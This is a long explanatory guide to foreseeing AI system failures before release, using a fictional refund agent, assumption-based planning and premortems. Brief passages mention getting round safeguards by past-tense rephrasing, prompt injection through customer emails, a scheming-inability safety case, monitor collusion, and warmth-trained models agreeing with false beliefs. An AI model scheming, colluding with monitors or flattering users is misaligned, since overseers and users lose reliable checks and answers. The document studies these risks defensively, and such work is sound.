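# Foreseeing how an AI system can fail before release: self-assessment, testing developer assumptions, and outside experts

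## What foreseeing failure involves and why developers miss things

Foreseeing failure means working out before release how an AI system could do harm, and checking the beliefs on which its safety depends. Engineers call much of this work hazard analysis. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) uses that term for any activity that tries to find and address safety or ethical problems in a product ahead of time. This work concerns the laboratories that train the largest models and every company that buys access to someone else's model and builds a product on it.

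A fictional company with nine employees is about to release a "refund agent", a program built on a language model bought from another company. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to $200. The company expects 50,000 conversations a month, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would occur about 50 times a month.

### Four terms

A failure mode is a particular way a system can do the wrong thing or fail to do the right one. For example, the refund agent might tell a stranger where a customer lives because the stranger quoted a valid order number.

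A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. In this case, the loss is a violent former partner turning up at the customer's new home. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for safety engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let the people with a stake in a system decide what counts as a loss, so stolen money, leaked data and a ruined reputation can count as well as injury.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. The refund agent is in a hazardous state as long as an order number alone gives access to a customer's details, even if no stranger tries it. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't choose the wind direction on the day of a leak, but they can take steps to prevent leaks. Similarly, the nine employees have no control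 over violent former partners, but they can change what the agent requires before it gives out an address.

An assumption is something the developer believes but hasn't shown to be true. The order number is a hazard because it is on the outside of every parcel, while the developer assumes that only the customer knows it.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. Customers deal with the whole refund agent, which also includes the instructions the company puts before each email (the prompt), the tools that look up orders and pay refunds, the order data, safeguards such as the $200 limit, the staff who handle complaints, and the outside firms that supply the model and process the payments. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level failures, which concern how the model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures,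 which are weaknesses in the software, permissions, infrastructure or oversight through which the model acts.

Developers can easily assess the wrong system. A Google DeepMind safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) rested on a model's inability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers first had to work out which system the claim covered. They identified eleven components in four layers. They did this because some abilities appear only in use. A model may pick up working knowledge of its situation from its instructions, memory, web pages or tool outputs, and a narrow test of the bare model would miss that.

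A system can also fail while every part of it works as designed, so looking for a broken part won't explain the failure. Leveson and Thomas collect examples. A car-rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers parked the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, which gave false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers expected. Nobody had put this behaviour into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

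The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the payment tool reports an error if it gets no answer within ten seconds, the prompt instructs the model to retry after an error, and the payment firm completes slow transactions anyway. Each part works as specified, but the customer gets $200 twice. The $200 limit does not prevent this because it applies to each refund separately. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts depend on and affect one another, so inspecting each part separately is not enough to show whether the system is safe.

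### How AI differs from ordinary software

Failures in complex software were hard to foresee long before language models, and the ferry story doesn't involve AI. But four things make an AI system's failures even harder to foresee.

The agent's inputs are open-ended. A web form for refunds accepts an order number and a reason from a menu, but an email can contain anything, including two orders at once, a threat, a joke, or instructions addressed to the agent. Its outputs also vary. The same email can get a different answer on a different day, so one good answer does not establish that the next will be good.

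Developers also train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it. A programmer can read the line of code that sets the rule in an ordinary refund program, but a language model has no such line. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that the mathematical objective used in training captures only part of what the developer wants, and that safeguards added afterwards may not carry over to every input. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some safeguards. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs, but their scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of their more reliable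 counterparts. A company that trained its refund agent to be friendlier and then checked it on those benchmarks would miss the problem.

Finally, a model may have abilities that nobody knows about at release. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The small company's bought-in model can probably answer emails in languages that none of the nine employees reads. The company didn't ask for this ability and may not have thought to test it, but Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards sometimes fail in languages that were rare in the training data.

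### Why the people who build a system overlook its failures

Developers mostly test for failures they already expect. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build on models that others have trained, as the refund company does. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 and sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 mentioned testing for failures. Only three mentioned first working out what was sensitive about their own application, and without that step developers can test only for the problems they already have in mind.

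The surveyed developers gave irresponsible or unintended use of the software the lowest importance score of any concern, 4.21 out of 5, yet it figured in 30.9% of the incidents. This comparison has limits. The highest score was only 4.56, so the developers rated everything as important, and a database of publicly reported incidents will under-count problems that the public cannot see, such as bad training data. Still, it is hard to picture from inside a company how customers will really use its product.

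*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) takes the term "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and offers it as a conjecture about why AI developers miss harms. Better evidence comes from an older experiment on cars, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) recount in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures belonged under each heading, including "all other problems". The 93 people who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "other". Another 29 saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If they had noticed the gap, they would have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14.0%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, giving 21.5% when the correct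 figure was 44.1%.

In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged the car less likely to fail at all. Likewise, when a team reviews its own list of failure modes, a list with large gaps can look nearly complete and can make the product look safer than a longer list would.

Plans have a similar effect. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students near the end of their theses when they would hand them in. The average best guess was 33.9 days, and the average actual time was 55.5 days, leaving out four students who had still not finished when the records stopped. Only 29.7% met their own best guess. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only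 48.7% met it.

A later experiment in the same series suggests why. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment and had them write down their thoughts while predicting when they would finish it. Nearly all (93.5%) wrote about their plans for doing it, but only 9.8% mentioned possible obstacles. Reminding students of how late they had finished past assignments made no significant difference. The optimism disappeared when students had to write out how the present assignment could end up being finished as late as the earlier ones. In that group, 60.0% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29.3% of those who got no such prompting. Their individual predictions were no more precise, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

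Applying the result about thesis dates to AI safety assessments is an inference, but the habit of mind looks the same. A team that has spent months planning how the refund agent will handle an email has pictured it succeeding in detail, but has not pictured it failing in comparable detail. If the parallel holds, reading about other companies' accidents will help little until the team writes down how the same thing could happen to its own product.

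Developers can also miss failures because they want to release quickly. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners about hazard analysis and surveyed nine more, and found that the obstacles included company culture and time pressure in competitive markets. The sample is small, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on the largest developers, who risk losing customers to less cautious rivals when they delay a release for more testing. The nine-person company may run out of money during such a delay.

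Colleagues also share beliefs, which limits how much a second reviewer from the same team can add. All nine employees have read the same specification and the same documentation from the model's supplier. If they all believe that order numbers are private, asking the ninth after eight have agreed adds nothing. Some beliefs are about other companies' work. Half of the interviewees in the study by Gao and colleagues relied on other companies to have followed good practice in preventing failures.

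### The order of the work

Each step below gives the next one something to work on.

| Step | What the developer does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| List assumptions | Writes down what must be true for the release to be safe | A list that picks out the load-bearing assumptions (if one is false, the conclusion that the system is safe falls) and gives each a signpost, an observable sign that it is failing |
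| Imagine failure | Supposes that the product has already failed and asks why (a premortem) | Stories of failure, with causes |
| Analyse the system | Goes through the parts, and the commands and feedback that pass between them | A table of failure modes and unsafe commands |
| Look elsewhere | Searches past incidents and checklists, and asks AI models | Failure modes that the team had not thought of |
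| Test | Tries the assumptions and failure modes on the real system | Results, including surprises |
| Estimate what is missing | Works out what the tests could have failed to catch | A limit on how much the results can support |
| Review and decide | Has colleagues attack the assessment | Objections, fixes and a decision on release |
| Bring in outsiders | Decides where its own knowledge or independence falls short | Criticism or tests by people with different knowledge |

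The order is a starting point, and real projects return to earlier steps. Martelaro and colleagues note that a test can set off a chain of events that reveals a new hazard, which the team must then add to the original list. A company may also need an outside expert well before the end if nobody on staff understands a subject such as payment fraud.

Who does the judging matters as much as the step. In self-assessment, the people who built the system examine it. In internal review, employees who did not write the safety assessment criticise it. In outside review, people who do not work for the developer criticise the assessment or test the system. Reviewers further from the project are more independent but know less about the system, and outsiders may never see how the developer trained it or what went wrong along the way. Outsiders also have biases. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers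 to predict when somebody else would finish a task, the observers made more use of that person's past record, but they guessed too late instead of too early. This opposite bias is useful to a developer whose own errors all favour release.

### "We can't anticipate everything"

Nobody can foresee every failure, and developers who skip this work often use that as a defense. Kristian Hammond, who directs the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), agrees that it is true, but argues in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that companies are wrong to use it to justify not looking at all.

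A search for faults is worth doing if its expected savings exceed its cost. The expected savings are the chance of finding each fault times the loss that fixing it would avert, added up over all the faults. None of those chances has to be 100%. For example, two employees might spend a week looking, at a cost of $5,000 in wages, and find only the double refund. If that fault would have struck one conversation in 1,000, with an average overpayment of $60, fixing it saves $3,000 a month. That covers the wages within two months, however many other faults the search missed.

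There is some evidence that looking for harms turns up more of them. *Farsight* (2024) reports a trial of a tool that helps people who are prototyping AI applications to imagine harms. Participants listed possible harms of an email summariser unaided, practised with the tool on a different application, and then listed harms of an article summariser, again unaided. They came up with more harms the second time, and many reported thinking about particular uses and people instead of the product in general. The harms were on average no more severe or likely than before, and the trial did not measure whether imagining more harms led to safer products.

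A more serious worry is that an incomplete search will falsely reassure people. The car experiment supports this concern, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. So the company should treat its list as incomplete and add protections that work against faults it never imagined. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the losses from the double refund and many other payment errors, including ones nobody had thought of. It would do nothing about a leaked home address, which is a good reason to spend more of the search on privacy leaks.

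## Writing down what the developer is assuming

An engineer at the refund company needed a way to match emails to orders and used the order number because it was handy. The design relied on order numbers being private, though nobody had decided that they were. Teams make many assumptions this way, so they can't just recall them and have to work them out from the system they have built.

An assumption can be false from the start or become false later. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) trace aviation accidents to both. The order number was never private, and a test before release could show that. The supplier might keep its promise to leave the model unchanged through release day but break it in March, and the company will find out then only if someone is checking the model for changes.

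### A one-page description

The team starts by writing down what it is about to release. Otherwise, someone may have to work out later which system the safety argument covers, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. One page is enough for the refund agent.

| Heading | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer emails about orders and pay the refunds that company policy allows |
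| Users | Customers, and anyone else who finds the support address |
| Data | Emails and order records, which include home addresses |
| Permissions | Look up any order by its number, pay refunds, and send replies that no employee has read |
| Safeguards | A $200 limit on each refund, rules in the prompt, and staff who handle complaints |
| Suppliers | The model's developer and the payment firm |

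The page should also list what the company relies on but does not check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives such a list for RobotCorp, a company that runs a coding agent on a Gemini model. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as configured, but it relies without checking on the underlying model, the internet, the law and the person who makes the decision. The paper also recommends recording how the system can change while the safety claim stands. For example, the refund company might note that it plans to raise the $200 limit before Christmas.

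### Instructions and enforced limits

The team should note beside each safeguard whether it is an instruction to the model or a limit that the software enforces. The payment tool's code enforces the $200 limit, so it rejects a request for $201 whatever the model writes. "Never give a customer's address to anyone else" is an instruction in the prompt. The model will usually follow it, but the software doesn't block the reply when it doesn't.

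*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes intended compliance from actual compliance. It adds that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify every dangerous behaviour first.

To tell the two apart, the team can suppose that the model ignores the rule. If the harm could then happen, the rule is only an instruction, and the team is assuming that the model will follow it in all 50,000 conversations a month. Enforced limits rest on assumptions too, mainly that the code covers the case that matters. The $200 limit, for instance, would let ten refunds of $200 through. Code also can't make every decision, such as whether a customer's kettle really arrived broken.

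### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. The method looks for the beliefs that an existing plan depends on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the work into five steps.

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. They deliberately don't require the assertion to be true or false, because people will insist that their own judgments are facts. To find unwritten assumptions, planners look for choices in the plan and ask what would make each one right. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about the wars it will fight. A promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals much less, because every army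 wants them. The refund company chose to send replies that no employee has read, which makes sense only if bad replies are rare or do little harm.

Planners then identify the assumptions that, if false, would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing in a 2002 book that shares the report's title, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

In the Army project, the RAND team and the Army's planners agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, and the plan stated only 15 of them. Looking back at nine examples from the list, Dewar and colleagues thought only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. Nine examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer who only copies assumptions from its own documents will miss the most important ones.

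An assumption is **vulnerable** if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers, which might be six months for the refund agent. Listing assumptions takes people who know the organisation well, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders are almost better at imagining what could change. They asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's new role. Each expert could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and these questions showed what the experts thought might change. A friend of one of the nine employees could do the same exercise with a sleep of six months. Good questions would include "Is it still the same model?" and "Has anyone found a trick that always gets a refund?"

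**Define signposts.** For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose an event or threshold that would clearly indicate that it is getting weaker or has failed.

The developer defines **shaping actions**, which are steps taken now to keep an assumption true. In an example from Dewar, someone with an unreliable car who is planning a dinner date takes the car in for repair.

Another step is to define **hedging actions**, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. For example, the same person asks a neighbour today about borrowing a car on Friday. At the refund company, getting the payment firm to reject duplicate requests would be a shaping action, and a daily cap on total refunds would be a hedging action.

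No company can take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a way to decide what can wait. If planners will get a warning before the assumption fails, an action can wait as long as the warning would leave enough time to complete it. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still do some good after the failure. For example, the company can safely wait to retest until its supplier gives notice of a new model, if the notice comes a month ahead and retesting takes a week. But it must act before the agent gives out a home address, because nobody can take the address back.

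### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure. It belongs to a family of structured techniques like those in CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual meant to help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, sets out four steps:

1. Write down the present conclusion where everyone can see it. For the nine employees this would be "The refund agent is safe to release on Monday."
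2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and note what information would overturn them.

The summary applies the method to the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. The initial assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. That assumption combined five beliefs, some much weaker than others. A credible witness had reported a white van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 of them. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The assumption "The agent checks who is writing" needs to be split up in the same way. The agent checks that an order number exists, and the company believes that whoever has the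 number is the customer.

RAND's method focuses mainly on what could change, while the key assumptions check also covers the strength of current evidence, and an AI developer needs both. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 work by Beebe and Pherson, has the group invite outsiders and classify its assumptions as supported, uncertain or unsupported.

### Ten assumptions behind the refund agent

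An AI developer can look for its assumptions about six things: the model, its inputs and users, its environment and permissions, its safeguards, its suppliers, and the tests themselves. Developers easily overlook their assumptions about the tests because a test result feels like evidence rather than belief, but a good score supports a release only if the test resembles real use.

Large developers also leave assumptions unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 50% for setting out its essential assumptions. The company acknowledged in the framework that its safety arguments needed many assumptions but did not spell them out. The paper suggested several that the framework might include, such as that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers, and that a monitoring model will not collude with the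 model it monitors.

The nine employees might produce the following table, in which all the figures are invented. The owner is the person who watches the signpost and has to act on it.

| Rank | Assumption | Owner | Evidence now | If it is false | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the customer knows the order number | Support lead | None, and the number is on every parcel | A stranger learns where a customer lives | Someone asks about an order from an email address that is not on it |
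| 2 | Text in an email cannot override the company's instructions | Lead engineer | Supplier's documentation and 20 attempts by one engineer | An outsider gets refunds or other customers' data | The agent looks up an order that the email did not mention |
| 3 | The agent passes every report of an injury to a person | Support lead | An instruction in the prompt and three trial emails | A dangerous product stays on sale | Staff find one such report among 200 closed conversations they read each week |
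| 4 | The $200 limit keeps fraud losses small | Finance manager | Code enforces it on each refund, but nothing limits the number of refunds | A trick spreads online, and 500 people use it in a weekend at a cost of up to $100,000 | Refunds in one day reach twice the usual total |
| 5 | The test emails resemble real ones | Product manager | Weak, since employees wrote all 200 | Good test results mean little | More than 25 of the first 500 real emails are of a kind missing from the tests |
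| 6 | Staff read every complaint within one working day | Support lead | True so far, at a lower volume | Errors continue for weeks | A complaint waits longer than that |
| 7 | The supplier gives notice before it changes the model | Lead engineer | A clause in the contract | The company's tests describe a model it no longer uses | Decisions change on 50 fixed emails that the engineer runs every day |
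| 8 | The agent is as safe in other languages as in English | Product manager | None | The agent leaks data in replies that no employee can read | Complaints in any language run at twice the English rate |
| 9 | The payment firm pays each refund once | Lead engineer | Ten trial refunds, all fast | Double payments cost about $3,000 a month | Two identical payments for one order within an hour |
| 10 | The agent follows the refund policy | Finance manager | Correct decisions on all 200 test emails | Some customers get wrong refunds or refusals | Staff find more than two errors in 100 decisions |

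The ranking depends on how bad the loss would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how good the present evidence is. University of Pennsylvania guidance on testing ideas in healthcare similarly starts with assumptions that have a potentially devastating impact and low confidence. The assumption about the order number comes first because someone could get hurt if it is false, and the evidence already points against it. If test emails don't resemble real ones, nobody is harmed directly, but the evidence for the refund policy assumption depends on that resemblance, so it ranks well above the policy. The company could release the system with either of the last two assumptions false, because it could measure the money lost and mostly put the losses right, but the release depends on the other eight being true.

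Dewar and colleagues suggest multiplying importance by the probability of failure when a list is too long. The refund company has little basis for estimating such probabilities, and even large engineering firms can get them badly wrong. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, cites the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, which were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. A column for present evidence is less precise than a probability, but people are less likely to mistake it for knowledge.

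Scoring can still help by starting an argument. *The value of testing riskiest assumptions* (2022) describes a UK government team that scored its assumptions together for impact and confidence. Some members gave an assumption 9 for confidence while others gave it 3, a disagreement that an average of 6 would have hidden. In explaining their scores, they reminded each other of research sessions where users hadn't read the text on the screen.

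### Acting on the list before and after release

The assumption about order numbers needs a fix rather than a signpost, because the company already has good reason to think it false. A good fix is to stop the lookup tool from returning home addresses, since the agent doesn't need them to pay refunds and can't leak them if it never receives them. Sending order details only to the email address on the order is a weaker fix, because it assumes that only the customer reads that mailbox, and a violent former partner may well know the password. Dewar warns that a plan made to deal with one threat can introduce assumptions of its own.

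Developers need to keep checking other assumptions after release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends deciding in advance which events will reopen a safety case, including model updates, a wider deployment and new information about threats. This seems uncommon. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked their safety claims to monitoring and governance once the system was in use.

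A useful signpost has to be clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found clear ones difficult to define for political change. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict, that would not show it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, so planners had to judge how many such cases would be enough. The refund company has a smaller version of this problem with complaints in Portuguese, so its table uses a rate instead of "customers are unhappy". The day's refund total is harder to fake than the size of each refund, because a fraudster can keep every refund at $199 to avoid attention, but a large fraud will still show up in the total.

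Someone must also act when a signpost appears. Leveson describes the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had recorded most of the practices that led directly to the leak, but the owner, Union Carbide, never made sure anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, and so lost its early warning. The refund company would make the same mistake if it raised its threshold for daily refunds every time a busy week set off the alert. The company could make it easier to act by letting the finance manager switch off automatic refunds without asking anyone.

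### How the exercise goes wrong

Some assumptions are too vague to be proved wrong. A team that assumes "the model is reliable" can keep assuming it after any number of bad refunds, because nobody said how many would refute it. The Uncertainty Project's *Assumptions* offers a sentence pattern that prevents this, in which the team states what is uncertain, what it will assume, and what observation by what date would make it reconsider. The refund company could write that it assumes the agent decides at least 98 in 100 refund requests correctly, and will reconsider if staff find more than two errors in 100 decisions by 31 March.

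Lists also go out of date. Dewar describes organisations that succeed with a plan and then forget the assumptions it depended on. Those assumptions become routine, and eventually they are so universally accepted that nobody can challenge them. The refund company should review its table whenever it changes the model, adds a permission or starts selling in another country, even if nothing has gone wrong.

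A team can also delete too many assumptions from its list. Dewar and colleagues accept that 2,000 would be too many to keep, but they advise deleting entries reluctantly and only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. In their example, planners could easily have deleted the assumption that the military threat in Europe would continue, because its disappearance once seemed very unlikely, but the threat did disappear.

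Assumptions that everyone shares are the hardest to catch because nobody recognizes them as assumptions. Dewar recommends showing the list to a newcomer with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites the newcomer to add something obvious. He reports that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions. The newcomer doesn't need to know anything about AI. For example, a courier who handles parcels all day could tell the nine employees that their order numbers are not secret.

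### Evidence that these procedures work

The evidence for this method is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test because planners can find a method useful without making better decisions. Dewar also gives anecdotes from later applications. In one, from late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume endless economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the warning came too late to help much because the market fell before the company had properly considered one.

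The key assumptions check has no better record. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improve analysis. The researchers read 63 intelligence documents, and only one rested largely on an assumptions check. They judged it good work from reading it, but did not measure whether its conclusions proved correct. Many documents from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on analysis from across the US agencies, listed their key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. The CIA assessments that used no structured technique generally did not state or question the assumptions behind their conclusions.

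Artner and colleagues cite only a few experiments, which tested related techniques and had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another. Some studies found that appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group, made people more confident in the view they already held. An assumptions check could likewise make the nine employees more confident in their beliefs if they challenged each one only as a formality.

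A team can produce a table like the one above in an afternoon, so this evidence is enough to justify trying the exercise at the refund company and tracking the results. After each incident, the owner would record whether a listed assumption had failed and whether its signpost had given any warning. If most incidents in the first three months come from assumptions that nobody listed, the team needs another way to find them.

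## Supposing the system has failed and asking why

In a premortem, a team supposes that its product has already failed and writes down why. The answers can reveal assumptions that nobody had listed and that the team would miss when reading through its plan. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article for managers.

### Klein's five steps

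1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, so that everyone is explaining the failure of the same thing.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the turn keeps going round until the group has recorded every reason.
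5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The announcement is needed because people keep their doubts to themselves. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a US research nonprofit, describes a class in which Klein showed the audience the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, but when he asked whether anyone had silently questioned it, hands shot up. Once the leader has declared the project a failure, raising a doubt is a way of answering the leader's question and no longer sounds like an attack on a colleague's work.

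The announcement may also change what people think of. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of the method from Klein's 2003 book, explains that people who ask what could go wrong still implicitly assume that the plan will work. This fits the experiment by Buehler and colleagues, in which students stayed optimistic until they had to write out how their current assignment could be late.

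People write before they talk because the first speaker influences everyone else. If the lead engineer opens by describing emails that trick the model, the conversation stays on tricks, and a support assistant who was thinking about courier collections never brings them up. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, has the facilitator forbid all talking for up to 20 minutes and move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. Four people independently writing down the same failure is also better evidence than four people agreeing with it in discussion.

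When people take turns reading out one reason each, the first speaker doesn't use up everyone else's reasons, and quiet people get a chance to speak. Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners. One man said nothing during the long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

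### The 30% figure

Klein supports the method with one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result. People gave about 30% more reasons when the experimenters presented an outcome as certain, but the experimenters did not judge whether the reasons were good. Someone who would list 10 reasons for a possible failure might list 13 for a certain one, and the extra three could all be wrong.

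Mitchell and colleagues also found that certainty mattered more than whether the event lay in the past or the future. When an event was certain, people explained it at greater length and drew more on specific episodes. Imagining oneself in the future may therefore matter less than it seems, and a leader who says "the agent might have failed by June" probably loses most of the benefit.

The stronger version of the claim has spread anyway. The EFCOG report reprints Klein's article and cites it as showing that the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

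### What later experiments measured

In 2018 the premortem was widely discussed, but there was little research on it. In *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) got 278,000 results from a web search for it but described only five studies as the bulk of the research since Klein's article.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured how confident 178 university students were in a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or was in a control group. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students had thought, and the experiment doesn't establish that. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had proposed solutions. A product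 team could likewise feel safe after listing fixes that nobody has built yet.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that imagining failure can also lead people to put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Across four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, particularly compared with people who imagined succeeding, but they did no more than the others to improve their results. These people were working on their own predictions and goals, so a product team may behave differently. Still, the nine employees could easily fill a whiteboard with fraudsters and unreliable suppliers and never mention their own decisions.

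Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) compared the quality of the risks that teams found using the premortem or brainstorming, in research that Gallop also presented in a dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one technique. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both.

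The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and these teams were also better at identifying the rare, serious problems that the project had missed. This is good evidence that a premortem can find risks that brainstorming misses, though the sample was small, with 101 people in only 17 to 25 teams.

Only one of these experiments observed people carrying out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the rest. Teams made fewer errors with the premortem and took no longer overall. But field challenges are short, and their errors are easy to see. None of these experiments followed products after release,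 so they don't show that a company that runs a premortem will have fewer real failures.

### Premortems on software and AI products

A team at Michigan Technological University tried the method on a planned system for lending tablets through rural libraries to people who had hardly used a computer. An app on the tablet would connect them by video to a human tutor. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022) report in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* that the software developers and the specialists in human behaviour had been worrying about different parts of the system. All six team members took part in two premortems, one on the tutoring session and one on borrowing and returning the tablet. A facilitator from outside the design team ran both sessions, which took about an hour and a half in total.

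The first session produced 17 failures and the second 13. Many had little to do with the code. A borrower might drop the tablet into the library's returns box, where it gets crushed, or a librarian might make the tablet sound hard to use. Considering the second example, the team realised it had only worked with librarians who already loved the programme. The team judged 15 of its 33 proposed solutions to be new to everyone in the room, but the paper doesn't say which of the failures later happened. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem can't guarantee finding every failure and shouldn't replace more deliberate methods where the hazards are serious.

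Evidence about AI products is weaker. In *Foresight for ethical AI*, Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023) examined four causes of harm from predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They argued that premortems on other systems had identified comparable risks for three of the four. But they matched the risks to the harms after the harms were known, which is much easier than predicting them.

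*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people worked out the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of software for allocating donor kidneys. The workshops used other structured methods and compared teams with and without AI help, so they don't show whether a premortem would have found more than an ordinary discussion. For now, the case for using a premortem on an AI product rests mostly on the torpedo experiment and on the fact that the exercise takes only an hour.

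### An hour on the refund agent

This session is invented. It takes place a month before the company hopes to release the agent and before anyone has promised customers a date. Six employees attend: the founder, the lead engineer, the product manager, the finance manager, the support lead and a support assistant who answers emails all day. The seventh participant is a friend of the company who handles returns at another shop. The EFCOG report recommends including a "wild card" like this, someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. The warehouse manager, who had no part in building the agent, keeps time and writes on the whiteboard.

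| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The product manager reads out the one-page description of the agent |
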